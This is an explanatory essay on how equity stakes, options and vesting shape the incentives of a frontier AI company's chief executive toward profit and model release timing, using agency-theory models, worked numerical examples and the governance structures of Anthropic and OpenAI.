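# How equity stakes in a frontier AI company shape an executive's incentives toward profit and product timelines

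## Equity stakes, and the claim made about them

An equity stake is part ownership of a company, through shares or rights to shares, and its worth rises and falls with the company's value. Chief executives of large technology companies usually hold one, as do many of their staff. Critics argue that a chief executive who owns part of an AI company will favour commercial returns and early release of new systems over caution, and that one who owns nothing will not. The reasoning comes from economics, where researchers have studied managers' incentives for half a century. The criticism has become more pressing as AI companies move toward stock market listings. AP (2026) reported in June that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was the last of three large AI companies to file preliminary papers. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a public prospectus in October.

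"Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable AI models of the moment. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates also took in over $500 million in the previous calendar year. Computing power is an imperfect marker of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 stayed under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A company needs only one model above that threshold to qualify, so the law can cover a developer and still miss some of its best models. It is simpler to define a frontier AI company as one that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest level of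 capability anyone has reached. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all fit this definition.

### Shares, options and vesting

A share is a unit of ownership. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets on the day of the grant. A speaker in *Beyond One Size Fits All for Startup Employee Options*, a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, describes drawbacks of options for employees. Employees have to find the money to buy the shares, and they lose it if the company then fails. If they leave and cannot pay, their options may expire after 90 days.

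Shares or options granted to an executive usually vest, or become the executive's to keep, in stages. A common schedule runs for four years, with nothing vesting until the end of the first. Suppose an executive receives 48,000 shares worth $10 each. After twelve months 12,000 vest together, and after that 1,000 vest every month. An executive who leaves after thirty months keeps 30,000 shares and gives up 18,000. If the price has doubled to $20 by then, the forfeited shares are worth $360,000.

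Had the company granted 48,000 options to buy at $10 instead, the executive's position would look different once everything had vested:

| Share price | Worth of 48,000 shares | Gain from 48,000 options at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $240,000 | nothing |
| $10 | $480,000 | nothing |
| $20 | $960,000 | $480,000 |

If the share price falls from $10 to $5, the shareholder loses $240,000, while the option holder loses only the chance of a later gain. Options therefore reward a rise in value without an equal penalty for a fall, which is one reason to consider a stake's form as well as its size.

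A stake in a private company is hard to turn into money because no public market sets a price and the holder can often sell only when the company allows it. A stock-market listing, or initial public offering, makes selling easier. In the United States, a company first sends a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, and waits for its review. Anthropic said its own draft gave it "the option to go public" once the review was complete. The company then publishes a prospectus, sets a price and sells shares to the public. Insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after the listing, often about six months, in which they cannot sell their shares. If the company in the example listed at month thirty at $20 a share, with a six-month lock-up, the executive would have 36,000 vested shares when the lock-up ended. If the price had fallen to $15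 by then, the executive could sell them for $540,000 but would have had no chance to sell at $20.

### Why companies grant stakes

Equity stakes are an answer to a problem with delegating work. Eisenhardt's *Agency Theory* (1989) calls the party who delegates the work the principal and the party who performs it the agent, and the problem arises when their goals differ. In most of corporate finance, the shareholders are the principal and the chief executive is the agent.

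Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) gave the best-known account of how owning less of a company changes a manager's incentives. A manager who owns an entire company and spends $100,000 of its money on a needlessly grand office bears the whole loss. If the manager first sells 90% of the company to outsiders, the same office costs the manager $10,000 and the outsiders $90,000, so the manager has less reason to avoid the expense. Buyers who foresee this will pay less for their shares, which passes the cost back to the manager. Jensen and Meckling called such losses, together with the expense of guarding against them, agency costs. A larger stake narrows the gap between what the manager loses and what the company loses, which is the standard argument for paying executives in equity.

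### Money and votes

An ordinary share carries two kinds of right. Cash-flow rights are the owner's claim on the company's profits and on the proceeds if someone buys it. Control rights are the power to make decisions, chiefly by voting and choosing directors. A company can separate the two, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three classes of stock that do so almost completely. One class, which the company will issue to its strategic business partners among others, has the same economic rights as the shares on sale to the public but almost no votes. Another consists of a single share for a company that the co-founders own together, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no economic rights. A body of trustees, whom the prospectus describes as "financially disinterested", holds the third class, which has no economic rights but can elect a majority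 of the board. A founder's share of Anthropic's profits is therefore a poor guide to that founder's power over its decisions.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's for-profit arm. Directors of a conventional company incorporated in Delaware, as many American companies are, may consider staff, customers or the public only so far as this serves the stockholders' financial interests, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC* (2026) explains. A public benefit corporation is also for-profit, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the particular public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity in the long term.

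The public benefit corporation form makes the most difference when someone offers to buy the company. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm, reported a Delaware ruling of 29 July 2026 that directors of a public benefit corporation need not maximise stockholder value when they approve a change of control. A conventional board has less discretion. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner, because it was so far above the company's estimated worth.

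Enforcement is weak, however. Under the Delaware Code, the intended beneficiaries have no claim against the directors. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public purpose, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth, if that is less. Under the same law, a director's shareholding does not by itself create a conflict of interest in striking that balance, unless it would do so in a conventional company. Critics of AI companies assume that owning shares does create a conflict.

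### The claim in five premises

Scholl (2024), in *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the complaint in its plainest form. AI companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release, and that equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building. Applied to a chief executive and laid out in steps, the claim needs five premises:

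1. A stake makes the executive richer when the company's value rises.
2. The prospect of that gain changes the executive's decisions.
3. The changed decisions favour profit and earlier release.
4. Favouring profit and earlier release conflicts with safety or the public interest.
5. An executive without a stake is free of the pull.

Company filings such as prospectuses and annual reports list what executives hold, which is largely enough to work out pay-performance sensitivity, or how much an executive's wealth changes when the company's value changes. In the earlier example, each $1 rise in the share price adds $48,000 to the value of the full grant. Filings provide less information about private companies and about executives' investments elsewhere, such as a holding in a supplier.

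Showing that equity changes executives' decisions is harder, because boards do not assign stakes at random. Founders hold large stakes and also differ from hired managers in temperament, so simply comparing executives with large and small stakes cannot separate the effects of equity and temperament. Vesting dates help because companies usually fix them years ahead. If executives behave differently in the quarter when their shares vest, temperament is a poor explanation. Researchers can assign incentives at random in laboratory experiments, but the sums would mean nothing to a chief executive. Equity may also have little effect on executives who are already rich, since someone with several hundred million dollars may not care much about another hundred million.

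Establishing the direction of the change requires separate evidence about what executives cut, hurry or postpone. A rising share price can reward patience if investors expect a careful company to win more customers, or if they fear lawsuits against a careless one. Competition could also explain haste. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers described a race they could not safely slow on their own, and asked governments and competitors to impose restraint on everyone. If they are right, an executive with no shares might choose much the same release date. Evidence from start-ups is similarly ambiguous. Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, observed that venture capitalists were giving founders more equity and more control while start-ups defied regulators and ran up billion-dollar losses. Because equity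 and control grew together, the pattern cannot show which of them encouraged the risks.

Profit and safety conflict where there is external harm, meaning damage to people outside the company that the company does not pay for. The relevant evidence is the record of accidents, recalls and liability. Share prices are little help because they leave out this harm. California's law indicates the scale legislators had in mind by defining catastrophic risk in terms of single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. But early release also has benefits for outsiders. If a new model speeds up medical research, a delay harms people who would have benefited from that research sooner. A separate argument is therefore needed to show that the release date that suits shareholders is too early for everyone else.

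The fifth premise does not follow from the other four. Even if a stake pushes an executive toward profit, other things may do the same. Running a company can bring a person benefits that other owners do not share, such as power, fame or influence, which economists call private benefits of control. An executive also depends on people who do hold equity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls staff and business partners with large interests in an AI company's future profits "superstakeholders", and argues that they push the company toward profit even where its founders have restricted shareholders' power. On this view the stakes of "all equity-compensated actors" matter, and the chief executive's is one among many. Testing the premise requires evidence from organisations whose leaders hold no stake. The obvious case is OpenAI, whose chief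 executive, Sam Altman, holds no direct stake, as Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*.

### Whose agent is the chief executive?

Corporate finance scholars recommend equity stakes because they align managers' interests with those of shareholders, and critics of AI companies fear stakes for the same reason. Both sides can accept that equity makes an executive attend to the company's value. A study confirming this would not settle their disagreement, which is about whose interests the executive should serve.

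Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, write from the investors' perspective. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from people who want a profit, then let self-appointed "mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. The usual worry is that pressure from founders, investors and staff with equity will lead these guardians to do too little for the mission. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but add that guardians who lack "interest-aligning incentives" and answer to no investor may do too much. Their leading example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment followed, and Unilever lost billions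 in market value. The next year Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls.

The case shows that people without a financial interest in a company can serve their chosen cause badly. It is weak evidence that a stake would have helped, since directors with shares might have dropped the mission. Fried and Reiter's evidence is also limited to three companies, the only ones they find that have ever installed guardians able to override investors. They count two of the three as failures.

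Critics of OpenAI start from its origin as a charity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that a nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its purposes and have no shareholders to serve. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* recounts how Altman told employees in May 2025 that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", which he called a simplification. A group of former employees filed a brief in federal court urging the judge to take the constraints of the original nonprofit form seriously. In their view, wider share ownership gave more people at OpenAI a reason to serve shareholders rather than the nonprofit's purposes. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes the related complaint that a prospectus warns potential investors, while the public, which bears other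 risks, gets no equivalent document.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose work is the starting point for the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, take a position between the two. They keep the shareholders as principal but deny that shareholders want only money. They argue that many would accept a lower return to avoid doing harm, and that a company should serve that wish as well as their financial interests. But they doubt that a widely held company will do so. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company and plans to raise profits by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that one decision to sell will not settle the outcome, feels little responsibility for it and sells. Directors who want to keep their posts anticipate such a bid and make the company dirtier themselves. An executive whose stake tracks the share price is then aligned with what shareholders do when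 they sell, which may be quite different from what they would choose if the decision were theirs alone.

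## How a stake changes the weight an executive gives to profit

### The manager who owns a fraction

In Jensen and Meckling's model, a manager who owns a fraction α of the shares loses α dollars of personal wealth for every dollar the company spends on something that the manager enjoys and the other owners do not, such as a grand office. A manager who owns 95% of the shares therefore keeps spending until the last dollar brings as much satisfaction as 95 cents of private money, while one who owns 1.4% continues until it brings only 1.4 cents' worth.

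Besides offices, their list includes charitable donations, the respect and affection of staff, and a bigger computer than the business needs. Safety work that earns the company nothing belongs on it too, since to a shareholder who cares only about money it is a donation. A testing programme that costs $100 million and has no commercial return costs a 1.4% owner $1.4 million and a sole owner the full $100 million. The critics' case therefore follows from standard shareholder economics, in which caution costs an executive more as their stake grows. But a small owner also bears only a small share of the cost of anything else they want, including a famous product launched at a loss. A small stake leaves a manager freer to act on private preferences, which makes outsiders safer only if the manager cares about their safety.

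Jensen and Meckling thought reduced effort was a more important conflict than lavish spending. They expected a manager whose stake had shrunk to put less effort into finding profitable new ventures, because new ventures are tiring and most of the reward goes to others. At an AI company, a larger stake should therefore lead an executive to pursue profitable ventures harder and to spend more carefully.

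In their model, outside shares carry no votes, so managers stay in control however few shares they still hold. The founders' voting share at Anthropic has a similar effect on general votes. Investors who expect waste can protect themselves by paying less for their shares, but people outside the company who may be harmed can't, because they aren't buying any.

### Incentive against risk

If a stake aligns the manager with the owners, it is natural to ask why owners do not insist on a very large one. Economists usually answer with a model of a linear contract, in which pay is a fixed sum plus a constant share of results:

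pay = β + αx, where x = t + ε

Here β is the fixed wage, x is the measured result, t is the agent's effort and ε is luck. The principal sees the result but cannot tell effort from luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, work out what such a contract is worth to an agent who dislikes risk:

value to the agent = β + αt − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

C(t) is the personal cost of the effort, r is how strongly the agent dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance of luck. The last term is the compensation the agent requires for an uncertain income. It grows with the square of α, so doubling the agent's share quadruples it.

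Suppose each unit of effort adds one dollar to the result and the cost of effort is ½ct². The agent works until one more unit costs as much as it pays, which gives t = α/c. The principal has to cover the agent's effort and risk in the total package, and so chooses the α that makes the joint gain, t − ½ct² − ½rα²σ², as large as possible. The solution is:

α = 1 / (1 + rcσ²)

If luck plays no part, or the agent does not mind risk, the agent's share α is 1, and the agent should in effect buy the whole business. The agent should keep 50 cents of each extra dollar when rcσ² is 1, and 10 cents when it is 9. A share of 1.4 cents corresponds to a value of about 70. On this reasoning, a company should give a cautious executive a small share if its results vary widely for reasons outside the executive's control.

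Holmstrom and Milgrom thought the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, where results build up from steady effort. It doesn't explain founders' stakes well. A founder usually starts with much of the company and sells parts of it to raise capital, so nobody has set the stake by weighing the founder's effort against their risk. The formula is more useful for judging the grants a board makes to a hired chief executive.

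### Duties that are hard to measure

The linear contract does not explain why many employers pay fixed wages even where they can measure output well. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation was that most jobs involve several duties. They give the example of a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but miss curiosity and creative thinking, so a teacher paid by scores has a reason to spend more time on basic skills and less on the others. Rewarding a duty that is easy to measure draws effort away from one that is not, which economists call the multitasking problem.

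For an AI executive, revenue and share price are easy to measure. Safety is much harder, because a careless company and a careful one can both go years without a serious accident. Call the value of one more unit of commercial work B₁ and the value of one more unit of safety work B₂. Suppose each extra unit of commercial work displaces d units of safety work. If nobody can measure safety at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward on commercial results comes to:

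α = (B₁ − dB₂) / (1 + a term for risk)

Suppose the company can measure commercial results perfectly, so that the risk term is zero. Let B₁ be $1 and d be one half. If a unit of safety work is also worth $1, the executive should keep 50 cents of each commercial dollar. If it is worth $2, the executive should keep nothing. If it is worth $3, the best share is negative, and the principal would do better to penalise commercial success. Executives' dislike of risk, the usual reason for weakening incentives, plays no part in this result.

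However, B₂, the value of a unit of safety work, depends on who sets the executive's pay. Shareholders who care only about money value safety work only as far as it protects the company. If a unit is worth 50 cents to them and $3 to the public, they will want the executive to keep 75 cents of each dollar earned from commercial work. The multitasking problem is an argument for weak incentives only when whoever sets the pay wants the neglected work done.

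In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concluded from 25 years of this work that strong financial incentives inside companies "can be very dysfunctional". He cited the bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to raise their bonuses. *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives* (Baskin) reports that pay for performance works better in stable industries and in jobs where success is easy to quantify. Running a frontier AI company fits neither condition well.

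Equity gives an executive more reason than an annual bonus does to protect the company's future, because a shareholder owns a claim on future profits. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016) that a manager whose pay emphasises short-term cash flow may neglect the company's long-term health. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same idea to explain how fast-food chains pay the people who run their restaurants. Franchisees own their restaurants' long-term value and keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while salaried managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. A manager with a strong sales bonus and no claim on the restaurant's future would have reason to run it down. Equity can correct for that kind of neglect, but it gives no reason to prevent harm that never shows up in the company's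 accounts.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. Instead of rewarding the neglected activity, a principal can restrict the competing one, for example by banning the release of untested models. The principal can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to someone with strong incentives and the others to someone whose pay depends less on results. Scholl's proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash is a version of the second remedy. Splitting the job stops working at the top of the company, where one person weighs the evaluators' advice against the revenue forecast.

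### Two measures of pay-performance sensitivity

The theory depends on α, which researchers have tried to measure. *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy, 1990) estimated that an American chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. Kevin Murphy later described this figure as an "effective ownership share". It treats shares, options, bonuses, salary adjustments and the chance of dismissal for poor results as if they were all ownership. By this measure, the typical chief executive owned about a third of one per cent of the company, which Jensen and Murphy considered too little to make executives pursue value.

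By this measure, a chief executive who owns no shares still has an effective ownership share above zero if their bonus or job depends on commercial results.

Hall and Liebman (1997), in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, replied that a small percentage can be a great deal of money. The median chief executive in their sample gained $1.8 million more when the company's shares performed moderately well, at the 70th percentile instead of the median. That raised total compensation, counting gains on shares and options, by more than 50%.

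The disagreement is partly about units. One can count the dollars an executive gains per $1,000 of company value, or the dollars gained when company value rises by 1%. The two measures rank these invented owners quite differently:

| Stake | Worth of the stake | Gain per $1,000 of company value | Gain per 1% rise in company value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of a $50 million company | $10 million | $200 | $100,000 |
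| 0.325% of a $10 billion company | $32.5 million | $3.25 | $325,000 |
| 1.4% of a $1 trillion company | $14 billion | $14 | $140 million |

The owner of the small company has by far the strongest incentive by the first measure, but the incentive of the executive at the trillion-dollar company is 1,400 times as large by the second.

Whether the percentage or the dollar value of a stake matters more depends on the decision. A corporate jet costs $50 million whether the company is large or small, so the percentage matters more, and an executive who owns 1.4% pays $700,000 of the price. A change of strategy or a major product may change the value of the whole company by some percentage, so the dollar value of the stake matters more. An executive in the bottom row may be careless about jets and still have a powerful reason to approve a model that would make the company 1% more valuable. Releasing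 a flagship model is closer to this second kind of decision, so a stake of one or two per cent in a very large company is not trivial.

Both measures track the market price, and an executive may know more than the market does. Murphy says that when he and Jensen recommended in 1990 that executives be paid more in equity, they assumed that share prices capture the long-run value of what executives do. They came to doubt that assumption after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Most of the companies involved, including Enron and WorldCom, had relied unusually heavily on options, although Murphy does not claim that the options caused the fraud. An executive who knows of a flaw in a new model that investors have not discovered is in a similar position, because the value of the stake depends on what investors will pay without knowing about the flaw.

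### A rule for a single decision

These pieces fit into one rule. An executive deciding whether to approve a plan adds up:

stake × change in company value
\+ weight on status × change in status
\+ weight on control × change in control
\+ weight on mission × change in the mission's prospects

The weights convert each motive into money, and the executive approves a plan if the total is above zero. If an executive would pay $5 million to avoid a public humiliation, a plan that causes one must be worth more than $5 million to them in other ways. Real executives do not do this arithmetic, but the rule shows exactly when a stake changes a decision.

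A plan might raise a company's value by $10 billion but add a 1% chance of an accident that does $3 trillion of external harm. The expected harm is $30 billion, so the world is better off without the plan unless it is worth more than $20 billion to customers and other outsiders. An executive who owns 1.4% of the company would gain $140 million from the plan, which an executive with no stake would not.

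If money is the executive's only motive, any positive stake leads to the same choice. The owner of 1.4% approves the plan, as do the owner of 0.1%, who gains $10 million, and the owner of one millionth of the company, who gains $10,000. Cutting a founder's holding by nine tenths would therefore not change the decision. An executive with no stake has no reason to approve or refuse the plan. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent on a fixed wage is similarly indifferent about how to divide a normal day's effort, and so does what the principal asks. If the principal is a board acting for shareholders, it will ask for the plan that brings in $10 billion.

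The size of the stake starts to matter once the executive cares about something else. Suppose the executive's sense of mission includes some concern for strangers, enough to give up half a cent of personal wealth to prevent a dollar of expected harm. Against $30 billion of expected harm this concern weighs $150 million. Suppose also that some executives would value the fame and influence of a successful launch at $200 million. The table shows their choices, in millions of dollars:

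| Stake | Gain from stake | Status and control | Concern about harm | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | −150 | −150 | refuse |
| 1.4% | 140 | 0 | −150 | −10 | refuse |
| 2% | 200 | 0 | −150 | 50 | approve |
| 0% | 0 | 200 | −150 | 50 | approve |
| 1.4% | 140 | 200 | −150 | 190 | approve |

In the first three rows, the executive's decision depends on equity, and the tipping point is a stake of 1.5%. In the last two, the executive would approve the plan even without shares. The critics' claim is right about an executive with some conscience and little ambition, but wrong about one who is very ambitious or who cares enough about harm to refuse at any realistic stake. For example, an executive who weighs each dollar of harm at two cents would give the accident a weight of $600 million, which only a stake above 6% would outweigh.

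The figures for status and concern are invented, so studies of executives' behaviour are needed to show how strong these motives really are. Commitment to the mission could also favour the launch, because an executive may believe that an early release will save lives or that a more careful company should stay ahead of its rivals. Such an executive may approve the plan without misgivings, even with no shares.

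### Executives who are already rich

The rule assumes that every dollar is worth the same to an executive, which is implausible for someone with billions. Economists often assume instead that a given percentage increase in wealth is worth the same to everyone. On that assumption, an executive with $14 billion who gains $140 million, or 1%, values it about as much as someone with $1 million values another $10,000. Most people would be glad to have $10,000 but would not put strangers at risk to get it.

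The same assumption implies that an executive's incentive depends on the share of their wealth that is in the company, not on the size of their stake. Suppose two executives own 1.4% and 0.14% of a $1 trillion company and nothing else. The plan raises the company's value by 1%, so it raises each executive's wealth by 1%. If the larger owner also had $14 billion in other investments, the plan would raise that executive's wealth by only 0.5%. A critic worried about incentives should therefore ask about an executive's other assets as well as the percentage held.

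This objection weakens the claim but does not refute it. An executive with no other motive still prefers to be 1% richer. For other executives, a weaker interest in money gives status, control and mission more influence over the decision, and status and control may favour an early launch. The value of money also does not have to fall so fast. Executives who plan to give their fortunes away may care about the next billion nearly as much as the last, since it would pay for just as many grants.

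### Harm the company has to pay for

The example also assumes that the company pays for none of the damage. In practice, victims sue, customers leave and regulators impose fines. To the extent that investors expect these costs, the company's value falls, and so does the value of the executive's stake.

In a version of the example a thousand times smaller, a plan adds $10 million and a 1% chance of a $3 billion accident, and the courts would make the company pay for all of the harm. The expected cost of the accident is $30 million, so the plan has an expected loss of $20 million. An executive who owns 1.4% of the company bears $280,000 of that loss, which is a financial reason to refuse the plan that an executive with no stake lacks. When the company would have to pay for the harm in full, the usual case for equity holds, because a stake makes the executive more careful.

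At the original scale, the company would have to pay a third of the damage, or $1 trillion, to cancel the expected gain, and few companies could pay that much. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, which limits how much liability can deter them. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and an accident would bankrupt it. The plan gives shareholders a 99% chance of owning a $510 billion company and a 1% chance of owning nothing, which leaves them $4.9 billion better off on average. The plan stops being worthwhile for them only if the company is worth more than $990 billion. Even if courts worked perfectly, shareholders in a smaller company would still favour a plan that, on average, costs the world far more than it earns them.

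An executive whose wealth is mostly in one company may be more cautious than these shareholders, who can spread their money across many. Suppose the chief executive of the $500 billion company holds 1.4%, worth $7 billion, and has $1 billion elsewhere. The plan makes this executive $69 million richer on average, but carries a 1% chance of losing seven eighths of the executive's total wealth. If equal percentage changes in wealth matter equally to the executive, the plan is about as unattractive as a certain loss of $29 million, so the executive would refuse it out of self-interest alone. Options would give less of this protection because they penalize a fall in the share price less. Shares give it only if the executive believes an accident would ruin the company and expects to still hold them when it happens.

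## How a stake changes the choice of release date

A stake can favour either an early or a late release, depending on when its holder can sell and what form it takes.

Suppose a company can release a new model now or test it for three more months. The delay would cost $6 billion in sales, and we assume for simplicity that the company's value would fall by the same amount. The extra testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 2%. If a failure would cost the company $100 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, the delay lowers the expected cost of failure from $10 billion to $2 billion. That saves $8 billion, so after the lost sales, waiting raises the company's value by $2 billion. An executive who owns 1.4% and never sells gains $28 million by waiting.

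Now suppose that a failure would take a year to show, and that the executive can sell everything in six months, when a lock-up ends. Suppose also that the share price does not already reflect the risk. Delaying the release will then lower the price because of the lost sales, but the added safety will not raise it, so waiting costs the executive $84 million. Waiting is less costly for an executive who sells only some of the shares early, and in this example it still pays for anyone who sells less than a quarter of their holding before the failure would show.

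The table gives the gain or loss from waiting, in billions of dollars, for all the shares together. It adds a case in which failure costs the company $50 billion, and assumes that outsiders would bear $500 billion of harm either way.

| Cost of failure to the company | Shareholders who hold | Shareholders who sell early | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | +2 | −6 | +40 |
| $50 billion | −2 | −6 | +40 |

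In the second row, waiting saves the company only $4 billion in expected failure costs, so even a shareholder who never sells prefers to release now. A rule that made executives keep their shares for ten years would change the decision in the first row but not in the second, where the problem is harm to outsiders. If courts made the company pay $25 billion of the outsiders' $500 billion loss, its failure cost would rise to $75 billion, and the long-term holder in the second row would be indifferent between releasing and waiting. If the company had to pay more, the long-term holder would prefer to wait, but the early seller would still want to release.

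The $6 billion is invented, but frontier models can lose much of their revenue share within months. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from rivals. A company that holds back a finished model for three months may therefore lose a large part of the model's lifetime revenue, unless it uses the time to improve the model. The loss depends on the use, since share halved in about nine weeks in programming but did not decline in translation.

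### What investors can see

The early seller's haste depends on the assumption about the share price. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* describes the ideal case, in which shareholders need not wait for an investment to pay off because the price rises as soon as the company makes it. If investors knew about the extra testing and believed the figures of 10% and 2%, the delay would raise the company's market value by $2 billion at once, so even someone selling the next day would favor the delay. In practice, investors can see that a launch is late but may not know whether the company spent the time on safety tests or on finishing a model that was behind schedule.

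*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that executives still have reason to rush a launch when investors expect it and mark the shares down accordingly. Suppose investors assume that every launch is rushed and take $10 billion off the company's value for the risk. An executive who waits gives up $6 billion in sales and gets no credit for the lower risk, so the executive rushes, as investors expected. Nobody is fooled, but early sellers receive $2 billion less than they would have if the company could have proved that it had waited. Stein likened the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better if they could trust each other.

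His model concerns earnings in general. A manager can raise this year's earnings by giving up more than that next year, for example by cutting customer service that would have brought in loyal customers. Investors cannot see the cut. The manager sells a fraction f of their shares this year and keeps the rest, and continues until the last extra dollar of earnings costs this much next year:

sacrifice = [(1 + r) / (1 − f)] × [1 + f × a / r]

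If investors require a 10% return and the manager sells no shares, the manager will give up $1.10 of future earnings for an extra dollar of current earnings, which is the efficient amount. If the manager sells a tenth of the shares, and investors give current earnings a weight of one half when they forecast future ones, the amount rises to $1.83. The manager is then turning down investments that would return 80%.

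Stein disagreed with Michael Jensen, who had blamed short-sighted management partly on managers owning too little stock. Either can be right about a release date, depending on when the executive can sell shares. An executive with no shares and a bonus based on this year's sales would launch now. Replacing the bonus with shares would give the executive a reason to wait if they could not sell the shares for years, but not if they could sell them in six months.

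The pressure is weaker when investors can infer little about the future from current earnings. If *a* is one tenth instead of one half, the sacrifice in the example falls from $1.83 to $1.34. Stein used this to explain why biotechnology start-ups could have high share prices while losing money on research. A loss-making AI company may not have the same freedom, because its investors may judge it by revenue growth or by the reception of its latest model. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat the choice between growth and profit margins as a multitasking problem, and suggest that investors change which of the two they stress. If they stress growth, a late launch can hurt the share price even though nobody expects a profit this year.

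Stein also warned against testing his theory by whether share prices rise when companies announce new investments. They tend to rise, and Jensen took this as evidence that managers have no reason to invest too little. But if managers approve only outstanding projects, every announcement will be good news, even at companies that reject many good projects. By the same logic, if an AI company's shares rose after it postponed a launch for safety reasons, that would not show that such companies postpone often enough.

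### Shareholders who want a short horizon

In Stein's model, shareholders would be better off if managers took a longer view. *Executive Compensation and Short-Termist Behaviour in Speculative Markets* (Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) describes a market in which shareholders may not want that. Investors disagree about what a company is worth, and part of its share price comes from the chance of selling later to an overly optimistic buyer. Existing shareholders can then gain by paying managers for short-term share performance, even if this reduces the company's long-term value.

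Suppose the company's share price is set by optimistic investors who wrongly believe an early release would win it a dominant position worth an extra $15 billion, and who ignore the risk of failure. Releasing now instead of waiting then raises the company's market value by $21 billion, which is that $15 billion plus the $6 billion in sales. If failure would cost the company $100 billion, the same decision lowers its true value by $2 billion. The buyers would bear that loss, so shareholders who plan to sell would want an early release and would have reason to let the executive's shares vest early.

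Huang, Chang and colleagues (2021) reported evidence for this theory in *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets*. They stress limits on short selling, or betting that a price will fall. Where short selling is difficult, pessimists have less influence on the price. Pessimists can't easily bet against a private AI company, and its early investors may hope to sell after a listing. A board that answers to those investors might see nothing wrong with a short-term pay plan. A regulator, or directors who answer to somebody else, would then have to require longer holding periods.

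### Options and the cost of failure

Even an executive who cannot sell for years may favour an early release if the stake consists of options, because their value can't fall below zero. Suppose the company will be worth $500 billion if it waits and $506 billion if it releases now, and that a failure would reduce either value by $100 billion. The table compares holdings that each cover 1% of the company, assuming the executive keeps them until any failure is known. The exercise price is the company value at which an option starts to pay.

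| Holding | Expected worth if released now | Expected worth after waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $4,960 million | $4,980 million | wait |
| Options at $400 billion | $960 million | $980 million | wait |
| Options at $450 billion | $504 million | $490 million | release |
| Options at $500 billion | $54 million | nothing | release |

An executive whose options have an exercise price of $400 billion can still lose money if the model fails, so they choose the same release date as a shareholder would. At an exercise price of $500 billion, the executive gains from the extra sales and is no worse off if the model fails. The choice switches at about $432 billion. An executive who received options years ago, when the company was worth a fraction of its present value, therefore has much the same reason for caution as a shareholder. A newly hired executive with options at today's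 price has a reason to hurry, even though a filing might list both with the same number of options.

### Raising money

A company that needs new money raises it by selling shares, so even an executive who never sells their own has reason to care about today's price. Stein argued that expecting to issue stock is enough to make managers favour the short term, and that managers of a company with ample cash can be more patient.

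In the release example, the effect is modest. If the company is worth $500 billion and raises another $50 billion, the new investors own about 9% of it. They will bear 9% of the loss from any failure, and if the price ignored that risk, they have paid too much. This reduces the existing owners' gain from waiting from $2 billion to about $1.3 billion, so they still do better by delaying. The pressure to release is much stronger if investors would refuse to invest at all without a launch. A company that then couldn't pay for its computing power might lose far more than $1.3 billion, and its chief executive would have reason to release now even if they owned no shares.

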